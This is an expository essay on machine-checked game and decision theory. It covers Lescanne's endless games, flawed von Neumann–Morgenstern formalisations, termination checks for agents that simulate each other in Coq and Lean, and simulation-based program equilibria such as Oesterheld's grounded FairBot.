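In the 2006 trees, every player has two options at each turn and the game always ends. Lescanne (2018), in *Dependent Types for Extensive Games*, drops both restrictions. A dependent type can vary with a value, and here `Choice a` and `Utility a` depend on the agent `a`, so one player may have infinitely many options while another has only one. Players can also judge outcomes without a common scale, as when one ranks flowers by colour and another by scent. Lescanne defines the trees by coinduction, which allows them to go on forever.

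In an endless game, a function that computes payoffs may never reach a leaf, so Coq would reject it. Lescanne instead defines a relation between strategy profiles and payoffs. He proves that each profile has at most one set of payoffs, and exactly one if its planned moves reach a leaf.

Defining "finite" precisely enough for a type checker exposed a small, easily missed mistake in a textbook. Martin Osborne's *An Introduction to Game Theory* defines a finite horizon by the length of the longest possible play. In Lescanne's counterexample, Alice names any natural number n, and Bob then makes n forced moves. Every play ends, but there is no longest one. Lescanne suggests that Osborne meant the least upper bound of the lengths.

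Lescanne's bolder claim in the paper is that escalation in the dollar auction is rational, although textbooks call it irrational. In this auction, which Martin Shubik described in 1971, two bidders take turns to pay five cents, which they never get back, or to give up and let the other have a dollar. If they keep bidding, they can easily end up paying more than a dollar between them, or even each.

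His argument uses subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing their own move at any point in the game, including points the plans never reach. The endless auction has an equilibrium in which A always pays and B always gives up. Paying five cents for a dollar is a good deal for A if B will give up next, and B does well to give up because A will never stop. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium. So at every turn, paying is part of some equilibrium, and two bidders who each expect the other to give up next can both go on paying forever. Lescanne also proves that play can continue forever in this way in a game whose players have no preference between the two possible results.

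I doubt that this refutes the textbooks. Each bidder's expectation turns out wrong at every turn, and the endless sequence of payments is not itself an equilibrium, because Lescanne's definition requires play to reach a payoff. He has shown that "each move belongs to some equilibrium" is too weak a test to rule out escalation in an infinite game. He accepts that a bidder who realises that money is finite would stop. He also fairly objects that models with a last round exclude endless escalation from the start.

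The paper's text explains that in an equilibrium, the chosen move must be at least as good as the other moves. The Coq definition, as printed, requires this comparison with only one alternative c′, which whoever writes the proof may pick. Picking the chosen move itself makes the comparison trivial. Read literally, the definition therefore accepts any set of plans that always leads to payoffs, including one in which player 2 in the game above takes 5 instead of 10. Moving "for every alternative" inside the conditions fixes this. The two equilibria of the auction pass the corrected test, as you can check by hand, but the kernel would have accepted either definition.

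### Expected utility in Isabelle and Lean

World functions return outcomes, and an agent facing uncertainty has to rank probability distributions over outcomes, which economists call lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies the preferences over lotteries that amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. They are the ones that satisfy these conditions:

- **Order:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences are transitive.
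- **Independence:** if the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a mixture of p and r to the same mixture of q and r.
- **Continuity:** if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove the theorem for any finite, non-empty set of outcomes in Isabelle, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. Their proof constructs the utility function from the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the best is $1,001,000 and the worst is nothing, and you are indifferent between $1,000,000 for certain and a lottery with a 98% chance of the best outcome and a 2% chance of the worst. Then $1,000,000 has utility 0.98. Continuity guarantees that such a percentage exists, and independence ensures that the utility of a combination of lotteries is the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

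Working in Isabelle led Parsert and Kaliszyk to a lemma that they say the literature never mentions. The independence condition lets you replace the first component of a mixture. If p and q are equally good, you may also want to replace p with q when p is the second component. The condition as written doesn't directly allow this, so the step needs a proof even though it looks obvious.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents the theorem in Lean 4, with a proof that the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Li also reformulates continuity in a way he describes as more precise. Under this version, if p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q and another is strictly worse.

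This version of the axiom, printed in the May 2025 paper, is too strong. Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges. Let p and q both be the lottery that always gives an apple, and let r be the one that always gives an orange. The axiom's conditions hold, so some mixture of p and r must be strictly better than p. But one of Li's own lemmas proves that p is strictly better than any such mixture. The same contradiction arises for every agent that has any strict preference. The axioms are consistent, but **only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them**, and for that agent the existence theorem is trivial. Requiring p to be strictly better than q, and q strictly better than r, would fix the problem. The uniqueness proof is unaffected because it doesn't use the axiom.

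Lean could not have caught this, because the proof is valid. The Isabelle version has a safeguard, because Parsert and Kaliszyk prove the theorem in both directions. The second direction is that every agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms, and they could not have proved this if an axiom excluded nearly all such agents. Li reports checking that preferences based on utility satisfy all the axioms, but the printed proof covers only independence.

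Li's applications to AI have similar problems. One definition is supposed to make an AI system avoid catastrophic outcomes. It requires that for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery that the system likes at least as much. This excludes nothing, because the system likes every lottery at least as much as itself. Li also claims to prove that reward models learned from suitable data have rational preferences, but the code introduces this statement with the keyword `axiom`, which makes Lean accept it without proof.

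A later Lean project, *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), is more explicit about its assumptions. For preferences that can be represented as a sum of separate utilities, it states the hard part of the construction as a single assumption, proves the results that follow from it, and uses Lean to check that the basic axioms alone don't imply it.

The data need as much care as the axioms. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses Lean to check equilibria in a competitive trading card game, with win rates stored as exact fractions. A Python program proposes candidate equilibria, and nobody has to trust it because Lean checks each one. But Lean will accept a claim based on a wrong win rate if the inequality still holds with that number, so the paper is wrong to say that the machine will reject a claim if any underlying number is mis-entered.

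*AIProver* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate mathematics into Lean. A separate judge decides whether the translation is faithful to the original.

Even a flawless formalisation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would not settle Newcomb's problem. A causal and an evidential decision theorist can agree about every pair of lotteries and still choose differently, because they disagree about which lottery you get by taking one box. The newer theories try to supply this link between acts and lotteries. Yudkowsky and Soares formalise it on paper for evidential and causal decision theory and for functional decision theory, their successor to the timeless theory. A search up to November 2026 found no Coq development of timeless, updateless or functional decision theory, and no version of Newcomb's problem in Coq, Lean, Agda or Isabelle. The closest machine-checked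 work is in Lean and concerns program games.

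## How proof assistants make recursive agents terminate

In a proof assistant, a function that runs forever is a logical problem as well as a practical one. Coq's standard example of a false statement is `False`, a type with no members, and here is an attempt to define a member of it anyway:

```
Fixpoint circular (n : nat) : False := circular n.
```

In Coq, the keyword `Fixpoint` introduces a recursive function. The function `circular` is declared to return a proof of `False`, but it only calls itself on the same number. If Coq accepted this definition, `circular 0` would be a proof of `False`. Everything follows from `False`, so we could then prove both that taking one box pays more than taking two and that it pays less. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* describes such reasoning as the circular proof that P is true because P is true. Coq and Lean therefore reject any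 recursive definition that they can't show to be safe, and agents that predict each other fail two different checks.

### Two functions that call each other

Let `Act` now have the members `C` and `D`, and let `flip` swap them. We can try to write a copier and a program that does the opposite as a pair of functions:

```
Fixpoint copier (u : unit) : Act := contrarian u
with contrarian (u : unit) : Act := flip (copier u).
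```

Coq rejects the definitions of `copier` and `contrarian`. If it accepted them, each function would equal its own body, so `copier tt` would equal `contrarian tt`, and therefore `flip (copier tt)`. No action equals its own flip, so accepting the definitions would introduce a contradiction.

Coq rejects two agents that copy each other's action, even though their equations are consistent. Its termination check ignores the functions' return type, so if it accepted these agents, it would also accept the same definitions with `Act` replaced by `False`, and each function would then be a proof of `False` that relies on the other.

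The check looks for an argument that shrinks with each recursive call. The documentation of the Rocq Prover (formerly Coq) illustrates this with addition. To add `S p` (the successor of p) to m, the function adds p to m and then takes the successor. The recursive call receives `p`, which is a piece of `S p`, and a natural number has only finitely many pieces, so the calls must end. A faulty version passes on the argument unchanged, and Rocq's error message points to that argument. Functions can also call each other if an argument shrinks with each call. For example, Rocq accepts a function that measures trees and another that measures forests, although each calls the other, because every call receives a smaller piece.

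The basic check is syntactic, so it also rejects some functions that obviously terminate. The Lean Language Reference gives a countdown function that Lean accepts when it matches n against the pattern n′ + 1, but rejects when it tests whether n equals 0 and then subtracts 1. Lean will accept the second version if the user supplies a separate proof that some quantity decreases with every call. No such proof is possible for the copier and the contrarian, because no quantity decreases with their calls.

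### A type of agents that take agents as input

A natural way to avoid recursive functions is to put the mutual reference into the type. An agent could simply be a function from agents to actions:

```
Inductive Agent := agent (choose : Agent -> Act).
```

Coq also rejects this definition, because `Agent` has a "non strictly positive occurrence" in its own constructor. A constructor's arguments may contain the type being defined as a value or as the result of a function, but not as the input of a function. `Agent -> Act` breaks this rule because `Agent` is the input. Lescanne's endless games satisfy it, since each position contains a function from choices to further games.

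To see what goes wrong, suppose Coq accepted the type. We could then write:

```
Definition run (a b : Agent) : Act :=
  match a with agent f => f b end.

Definition opposite : Agent :=
  agent (fun x => flip (run x x)).
```

The function `run` takes out the function inside `a` and applies it to `b`. The agent `opposite` works out what its opponent does against itself and returns the other action. Now let `opposite` play itself. Substituting the definitions gives

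run opposite opposite = flip (run opposite opposite),

which is impossible for the same reason as before. Neither definition is recursive, so the termination check would find nothing wrong with them. **The type alone is enough to produce the contradiction.**

The counting argument from the regress of conditionality also applies here. The constructor would turn each function from agents to actions into a different agent, but by Cantor's theorem there are more such functions than agents, even if there are infinitely many agents.

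The Rocq Prover documentation gives two other rejected types and proves `False` from each after switching the check off. The first is a proposition `I` with the constructor `(I -> False) -> I`, so a refutation of `I` proves `I`. Any proof of `I` would contain a refutation of `I`, and applying that refutation to the proof gives `False`. This argument refutes `I`, so the constructor turns it into a proof of `I`, and the refutation and the proof together give `False`.

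The second type, `Lam`, has the constructor `(Lam -> Lam) -> Lam` and shows that the two checks depend on each other. A recursive function could take a member l of `Lam`, extract the function f inside it, and call itself on f(l). The termination check accepts this because it counts anything f returns as smaller than l. That is correct for types that pass the positivity check, but `Lam` fails it. If f returns its input unchanged, f(l) is l and the calls never end.

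Adding another layer of functions doesn't help. In the regress of conditionality, an agent responds to another agent's whole rule instead of its action, which suggests a constructor argument such as `(Agent -> Act) -> Act`. Inoue (2025), in *positive vs strictly positive occurrence*, reports that Lean rejects a type of this shape with an error about a "non positive occurrence". He objects to the wording because an input of an input is usually considered positive, though not strictly positive. But there is a good reason to reject the type: if we replace `Act` with Coq's type of all propositions, we can derive a contradiction by Cantor's argument.

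### Programs as syntax trees

The usual solution is to stop treating an agent as a function. An agent is instead a piece of text, or more conveniently the tree that a parser would make from the text, and a separate evaluator says what it does. Here is a language with three kinds of program:

```
Inductive Prog :=
  | Const (x : Act)   (* always play x *)
  | Copy              (* run the opponent, play the same *)
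  | Opposite.         (* run the opponent, play the other *)
```

Coq accepts this type because no constructor takes a function as input. A practical language would have more constructors, but they would still build finite trees, and a program like CliqueBot could compare two trees by comparing smaller and smaller subtrees. This type also avoids the counting problem, because most functions from programs to actions don't correspond to any tree.

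The regress comes back when we write the evaluator:

```
Fixpoint run (me opp : Prog) : Act :=
  match me with
  | Const x  => x
  | Copy     => run opp me
  | Opposite => flip (run opp me)
  end.
```

The recursive calls swap the two programs without shrinking either, so Coq rejects the definition. No termination argument can fix this, because any function that satisfied these three equations would make `run Copy Opposite` equal to its own flip. No such function exists, computable or not. Any encoding must therefore drop part of the specification, and the ones below differ in which part they drop.

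### Fuel

The most common choice is to add a natural number, called fuel, that falls by one with each call. The evaluator may now also return `None`, meaning "no answer":

```
Fixpoint run (fuel : nat) (me opp : Prog) : option Act :=
  match fuel with
  | 0 => None
  | S n =>
      match me with
      | Const x  => Some x
      | Copy     => run n opp me
      | Opposite => option_map flip (run n opp me)
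      end
  end.
```

Here `option_map flip` swaps the action if there is one and leaves `None` unchanged. Coq accepts the definition because every recursive call receives `n`, a subterm of `S n`. When `Copy` meets `Const D` with 1 unit of fuel, it uses that unit to start the simulation and gets `None`. With 2 or more units, the simulation has at least 1 left, which is enough to return `D`.

Forster (2021), in *Computability in Constructive Type Theory*, uses the same method in Coq to represent computations that may not halt. Since every function in Coq is total, he represents a partial function from A to B by a total function that takes a member of A and a number of steps, and returns a member of B or nothing. He calls such a computation stationary if an answer never changes once it appears. He could have used relations between inputs and outputs instead, as Lescanne does for payoffs, but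 some relations describe functions that no program can compute.

Our evaluator is stationary. We prove this by showing that an answer found with n units of fuel is also the answer with n + 1. With no fuel there is never an answer, so the claim holds for n = 0. Suppose it holds for n and every pair of programs, and that `run (S n) p q` gives an answer. If p is a constant, more fuel makes no difference. Otherwise p got its answer by running q with n units, and by assumption q gives the same answer with n + 1, so p gives the same answer with n + 2. We can therefore define "p plays x against q" as "`run` gives `Some x` for some amount of fuel", without mentioning any particular limit. Duclaux and colleagues use the same kind of definition for what their programs play.

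We can now state the regress of two copiers as a theorem and prove it:

```
Theorem copiers_never_answer :
  forall n, run n Copy Copy = None.
Proof.
  induction n as [| n IH].
  - reflexivity.
  - exact IH.
Qed.
```

The first bullet handles fuel 0, where the evaluator returns `None` by definition. In the second, the assumption `IH` is that the copiers return `None` with n units of fuel. With n + 1 units, the first copier runs the second with n, so the goal reduces to `IH`.

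The same argument covers every pair of programs that simulate each other, but we have to prove the claim for all such pairs at once, because the programs swap places at each call. The claim is trivial with 0 units of fuel. Suppose that with n units, no program of the form `Copy` or `Opposite` gets an answer when it plays another program of either form. With n + 1 units, the first program runs the second with n units and gets `None`. `Copy` returns that `None`, and so does `Opposite`, because `option_map flip` leaves `None` unchanged.

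This proof establishes something that no single run could, because if `run 1000` returns `None`, the programs might never answer, or they might need 1,001 units. In this tiny language, every pair that ever answers does so within 2 units, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. In a language that can express every computable function, no program can tell them apart for every pair, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

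Adding "no answer" also removes the contradiction. The equations for `Copy` against `Opposite` had no solution among `C` and `D`, but `None` solves them because flipping `None` gives `None`. Lean can use this to define the evaluator without fuel. According to the Lean Language Reference, a function that returns an optional value may call itself on arguments that don't get smaller if the user marks it as a partial fixpoint. Lean first proves that some function satisfies the equations, then lets the user reason with them. Programs that run each other forever evaluate to `none`.

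Lean also has a more permissive keyword, `partial`, which would let us write an evaluator that returns a plain `Act`. The kernel only requires that the type has at least one member. It treats the function as an opaque constant and never unfolds it, so we can't derive the impossible equation or prove anything useful about how the agents play. The compiled program still runs, and still loops when two copiers meet.

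### Computations that may run forever

Instead of cutting a computation off, we can describe all of it, even if it is infinite. Members of an inductive type such as `nat` contain only finitely many nested constructors, but members of a coinductive type may contain infinitely many. The following type describes a computation that either returns an action now or takes a step and continues:

```
CoInductive Comp :=
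  | Return (x : Act)
  | Step (rest : Comp).

CoFixpoint play (neg : bool) (me opp : Prog) : Comp :=
  match me with
  | Const x  => Return (if neg then flip x else x)
  | Copy     => Step (play neg opp me)
  | Opposite => Step (play (negb neg) opp me)
  end.
```

The argument `neg` starts as `false` and records whether the final answer needs flipping. Running `Copy` against `Const D` gives `Step (Return D)`. Running `Copy` against itself gives `Step (Step (Step ...))` without end.

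Coq accepts `play` although no argument shrinks, because a corecursive definition must instead place each recursive call directly inside a constructor. This ensures that we can always compute the next piece of the result in finite time. The type `False` has no constructors to put a call inside, so corecursion can't prove it.

We still can't write a function that takes a `Comp` and returns its final action, since it would have to get through all the steps first. We can instead define an inductive relation in which `Return x` yields x and `Step c` yields whatever c yields. Because the relation is inductive, a computation yields an action only when it reaches one after finitely many steps. Lescanne treats endless games similarly, with an inductive predicate `Convergent` that picks out the strategy profiles whose planned moves reach a payoff.

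The coinductive and fuel versions carry the same information. If `play` returns an action after k steps, then `run` first finds that action with k + 1 units of fuel. The coinductive version is often more elegant because its statements don't mention a fuel limit. But the two copiers still need an action, and `play` gives them only an endless series of steps.

### Self-reference one step later

The coinductive check has the same weakness as the termination check, because it examines only the form of the code. `play` needs `neg` because Coq rejects the simpler version of the `Opposite` case, which is a step followed by a function that flips the final answer of `play opp me`. In that version, the recursive call is inside another function as well as inside `Step`.

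In guarded recursion, the types keep track of the delay. For any type A, the type ▷A, read "later A", contains members of A that become available one step from now. A member of A can always be delayed, but a member of ▷A can't be used early. The central rule is that any function f from ▷A to A has a fixed point, meaning an x in A such that x = f(x delayed by one step). For propositions, this becomes

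(▷φ → φ) → φ.

If you can prove φ from the assumption that φ holds one step later, then φ holds. This rule has the same shape as Löb's theorem, with "later" in place of "provable".

This is ordinary induction, though it may look like the circular proof we began with. Suppose a proposition is true or false at each stage 0, 1, 2 and so on, where at stage n we look at most n steps ahead. Define ▷φ to be true at stage 0 for every φ, and true at stage n + 1 exactly when φ is true at stage n. Assume that ▷φ implies φ at every stage. At stage 0, ▷φ is true, so φ is true. If φ is true at stage n, then ▷φ is true at stage n + 1, and so is φ. Therefore φ is true at every stage.

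The rule doesn't prove `False`, because that would require ▷`False` to imply `False`, and at stage 0 ▷`False` is true but `False` is not. Unrestricted recursion does prove `False`, because it only requires `False` to imply `False`, which always holds.

With ▷ we can return to the idea of agents as functions, using two type equations:

- Comp = Act or ▷Comp
- Agent = ▷Agent → Comp

The possible agents at stage n + 1 depend only on the possible agents at stage n, so the definition isn't circular. We can't write the paradoxical agent `opposite` in its old form. It receives x one step later, so it can't compute now how x plays against itself, and it has to return a delayed computation. When it plays itself, the result is a step followed by the flip of that same result, and the only solution is a computation that keeps taking steps forever.

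Coq and Lean don't have ▷ built in, but a user can define the stages in either system and prove the rule. This gives a consistent type of agents that take agents as input, which ordinary inductive types can't provide. Two copiers defined this way still never return an action.

### Choosing an action when the fuel runs out

A program game needs an action from every player. The simplest way to get one is to replace `None` with a default, here cooperation:

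```
Fixpoint runD (fuel : nat) (me opp : Prog) : Act :=
  match fuel with
  | 0 => C
  | S n =>
      match me with
      | Const x  => x
      | Copy     => runD n opp me
      | Opposite => flip (runD n opp me)
      end
  end.
```

Every program now returns an action against every opponent. Two copiers cooperate with any amount of fuel, because the innermost call returns the default, `C`, and the others copy it. If we change the default to `D`, they defect instead. Both outcomes satisfy the equations a = b and b = a, so the default determines which one we get.

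When `Copy` plays `Opposite`, the limit matters as well. Let cₙ be the action of `Copy` with n units of fuel, and oₙ the action of `Opposite`. Both start at `C`, and the code gives

cₙ₊₁ = oₙ and oₙ₊₁ = flip(cₙ).

The first few values, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, are:

| Fuel | `Copy` plays | `Opposite` plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 2, 2 |
| 1 | C | D | −1, 3 |
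| 2 | D | D | 0, 0 |
| 3 | D | C | 3, −1 |
| 4 | C | C | 2, 2 |

Together, the two equations give cₙ₊₂ = flip(cₙ), so an action reverses after two more units of fuel and returns after four. The cycle has period 4 and passes through every possible outcome of the game. The outcome therefore never settles, however much fuel the programs have. For example, with 1,000 units both programs cooperate, but with 1,001 the copier gets the worst payoff. Making defection the default shifts the cycle by two places, as two extra units of fuel would.

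With `runD`, the evaluator is no longer stationary, so the copier loses its main advantage, which was that it never cooperated with a defector if it could finish its simulation. It now copies what its opponent would do with one unit less, which may not be what the opponent does.

We can design another program to exploit this. If the language has a constructor `Wait p`, which uses one unit of fuel and then continues as p, W can be nine `Wait`s followed by `Const D`. With 10 units of fuel, W waits nine times and uses the last unit to defect. The copier uses one unit to start simulating W, which leaves nine for the simulation. The simulation uses them all waiting and returns the default `C`, so W gets 3 and the copier gets −1.

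The cycle disappears if we apply the default only once, at the end. We run the original evaluator, keep `None` throughout the nested calls, and replace it with `D` if the outermost call returns `None`. Since that evaluator is stationary, each player's action can change at most once as fuel grows, from the default to the real answer. The copier also never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only when its simulation has finished. But two copiers now always defect. If we make the final default `C` instead, they cooperate, but W can exploit the copier again.

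A step limit guarantees that every match ends, but it doesn't make the copiers' simulations reach an answer. The programmer's choice of default determines whether they both cooperate or both defect. If the default is to cooperate, an opponent can exploit a fixed limit. W needs exactly 10 units of fuel to do this. With 9 it runs out before it can defect, and with 11 the copier sees the defection and defects too.

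## Simulation that stops at random

An opponent can exploit a fixed step limit if its programmer knows when the simulation will run out. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program whose simulations stop at random instead. This program, the grounded FairBot, cooperates at once with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent on its own source code and copies the result:

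```
if random() < ε:
    return C
return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

This program is CopyBot with a random chance of stopping the simulation. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

### Why two grounded FairBots halt and cooperate

When two grounded FairBots meet, each call stops with probability ε and otherwise starts the next call. The chance that the chain is still going after n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last call returns C, and every earlier call copies it, so each program cooperates with probability 1.

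The average number of calls in a chain is the sum of the probabilities of reaching the first call, the second, the third and so on:

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + ... = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.05, computing each player's action takes 20 calls on average, including the first. The chance of more than 100 calls is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance of reaching Python's limit of roughly a thousand nested calls is about 5 in 10²³.

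The chain could still be endless, because every draw could come out above ε, although this has probability 0. Coq would therefore still reject the program as an ordinary recursive function. An evaluator with n units of fuel fails to return an answer for two grounded FairBots with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The random exit also changes the equations. If a and b are the two programs' probabilities of cooperating, then

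a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a,

and the only solution is a = b = 1. The equations for two CopyBots also allowed mutual defection. If the exit returned D, mutual defection would be the only solution, so the programmer still selects the outcome.

If the opponent is a program that runs its own opponent and does the opposite, then b = 1 − a, and the solution is a = 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.513 when ε is 0.05. Both probabilities approach 1/2 as ε shrinks, whereas with a step limit and a default action, the same pair cycled through all four outcomes as the limit grew.

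### Why the opponent should cooperate

Let p be the probability that some opponent cooperates when it plays the grounded FairBot, and suppose for now that this opponent always halts. The FairBot runs the same program on the same input with fresh random draws, so the simulation also returns C with probability p. The FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In the payoffs used throughout, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 to you and your own costs you 1, so the opponent can expect

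3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff increases with p, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. A second grounded FairBot does this, so the pair is a program equilibrium. With ε = 0.05, a program that always defects gets an average of 0.15, and the FairBot loses an average of 0.05. If ε is above 2/3, the FairBot so often cooperates without simulating its opponent that the opponent earns more by defecting.

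This argument depends only on the opponent's probability of cooperating, not on its code. Delaying tactics that beat a fixed limit don't help, because the simulation runs the opponent to the end and reaches its defection. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld points out that only one of the two programs needs the random exit, so plain CopyBot and a grounded FairBot also form a cooperative equilibrium.

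### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

The same construction works for other two-player games. It starts from a repeated-game strategy that consists of a first move and a rule for reacting to the opponent's last move. The program makes the first move with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the simulated move. Applying this construction to tit for tat gives the grounded FairBot.

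Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they come from, including how far an opponent can exploit them. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If the repeated game ends with probability 0.05 after each round, it lasts 20 rounds on average, so the loss comes to 0.05 per round. The grounded FairBot also loses 0.05 on average in its single game.

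These programs have access to only one move by the opponent, which rules out some well-known strategies. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it needs both players' last moves. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. A program could run more simulations to get this information, but the number of simulations would then grow very rapidly.

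The explosion is easiest to see with three players. Suppose each program exits with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. With ε = 0.05, each call makes 1.9 further calls on average, so we can expect about 613 simulations at the tenth level. Let h be the probability that a call ever halts. Either it exits at once or both of its simulations halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller one is correct, so for ε = 0.05 the programs halt about 5% of the time.

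In some games, it is enough to simulate one other player, chosen at random. Suppose each of three players can give everyone 1 point or keep 2 for themselves. If one player defects with probability q, the other two copy defections they see in simulation, directly or through each other, so each defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). On average, the first player gains q points by defecting and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) because the others defect. The loss is at least as large as the gain when ε is at most 1/3, so cooperation is then an equilibrium.

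This works because a defection hurts everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a game where a player does need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave the points alone, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 from player 3 to player 2. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may be retaliating against player 3. Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish, and no choice of simulation probabilities fixes this.

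### Making every simulation stop together

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve the problem by treating random numbers as an input. Each program receives an endless sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and a program that simulates another chooses the sequence that the simulated program receives.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.61, 0.34, 0.02. The third number is the first one below ε, so the program simulates two earlier rounds. It first runs every player's program, including its own, on the sequence that starts at 0.02. Because that number is below ε, those programs act immediately. It then runs them all on the sequence that starts at 0.34, where each simulates one earlier round. The program now has a history of two rounds, to which it can apply any repeated-game strategy, including grim trigger. All the simulations stop at the same number, so they can't be nested more than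 two deep. The simulated programs have no access to how many numbers came before their own sequence, just as players in a repeated game can't tell whether the current round is the last.

Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs halt against each other with probability 1, even if they use different values of ε. The programs also halt with probability 1 if one player submits another kind of program, provided that it meets several conditions, such as never running itself and making only finitely many calls.

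Running time is a problem if the programs repeat work. With three players and 20 steps to look back, the programs make 4²⁰ calls, or about a trillion, but only 60 of the simulations are different. Storing and reusing results avoids this repetition. If at least two players use an ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite without stored results. Storing them makes it finite, and it grows only polynomially in 1/ε, as long as the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

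### Which payoffs simulation can sustain

In the simplest case, all the programs receive the same random sequence. If they also use the same ε, Cooper and colleagues show that each player's expected payoff is exactly ε times the total it would get in the corresponding repeated game, so results about repeated games carry over. For a small enough ε, an equilibrium of these programs can give the players any combination of payoffs they could reach by coordinating their choices, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could force on them.

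Apart from the word "strictly", this covers everything Tennenholtz achieved by comparing source code. It also covers outcomes that require shared randomness, such as letting a random number decide which of the two cars at the narrow bridge goes first.

The players also have private random numbers, which they could use to hide their plans. The simulations therefore report when a program reads its private numbers, and the other programs can then punish it. Interviewed by Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld accepts that players might have good reasons for private randomness, such as choosing a password. Under this scheme everyone could predict the password, and only the threat of punishment would stop the others from using it.

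He also acknowledges that sharing randomness takes more coordination than the original grounded FairBot needed. Programs with slightly different values of ε still halt, but they no longer correspond to players of one repeated game. Programs that draw random numbers from different sources are effectively in the harder case without shared randomness.

A game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces shows what they lose in that case. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

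| Choices | Gold pieces |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer, the others cooperate | 9 for the one who hires, 10 for each of the others |
| At least one defects, at most one hires a lawyer | 14 for each defector (only the first two if all three defect), 0 for the rest |
| At least two hire lawyers | 9 each |

With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because two of them can hold the third to 9 by hiring lawyers together. Without it, each pirate has to simulate the others using its own random numbers. Pirate 1 can then defect with probability 3/4, based on the number just after the one that stops the simulations. All of pirate 2's simulations contain the same later number, so pirate 2 sees pirate 1 defect either every time or never. The same is true of pirate 3, but pirates 2 and 3 use different sequences, so each sees defection with probability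 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does.

If the others hire lawyers when they notice, both do so with probability 9/16. When pirate 1 really defects, it gets 9 with that probability and 14 otherwise, an average of about 11.19. When it really cooperates, it averages about 9.44. Overall, pirate 1 gets 10.75, more than 10. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 gets about 10.66, and mixing the two punishments is no more effective. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of these programs.

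Cooper and colleagues turn this example into a general test. Suppose a player deviates with probability q, and each of the others independently switches with probability q to a punishment, which may depend on the deviation they saw. An equilibrium is possible only if the others have punishments that keep the deviator from gaining, whatever the deviation and q. This condition is also sufficient if deviating lowers the player's payoff by at least a small amount proportional to q. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes the test. If you defect with probability q and the other player does too, you expect 3(1 − q) − (1 − q) = 2(1 − q), which is less than 2.

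The pirates fail the test because their punishment works only if two players apply it at the same time. Whether punishments coincide doesn't matter when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. In such games, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by randomising independently, provided again that each player gets strictly more than the others could force on them.

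The game in which player 1 moves points between the others is of this kind. Each program now sees the history and can identify the first defector. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q but loses at least 6q(1 − ε) in total from player 3's retaliation and player 1's transfer, so cooperation is stable when ε is below 1/6.

The new programs also improve on the original ones in two-player games. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then returns either $2 or $4. The longer history lets player 1 check that player 2 returns each amount about half the time, as an equilibrium might require. The original programs observe only one action, and they can't sustain any equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 randomises.

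### The limits of running other programs

In another version of the game with $3, player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. The programs described so far can't sustain the fair outcome, in which player 1 gets $4 and player 2 gets $2, but a simple equilibrium using a different simulation-based program can. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4. Player 1 submits one that runs player 2's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4.

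Player 1 must run player 2's program at least twice to stop player 2 from gaining by being greedy, and two runs are enough. If player 2 is greedy with probability g and player 1 runs the program once, player 2 expects (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which reaches 2.25 at g = 1/4. With two runs, player 2 expects (1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³, which is never more than 2. Player 1 can run the program twice because it doesn't simulate anyone.

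Cooper and colleagues therefore consider every program that uses its opponents' code only by running it. They also require that the programs still halt if a player replaces one of them with any program that halts on the same inputs. This excludes programs that punish a wrong action by looping forever. For each remaining program, they define a random "time step", the depth of its tree of simulations. If a player deviates only from step t onwards, only opponents at step t + 1 or later can detect the deviation.

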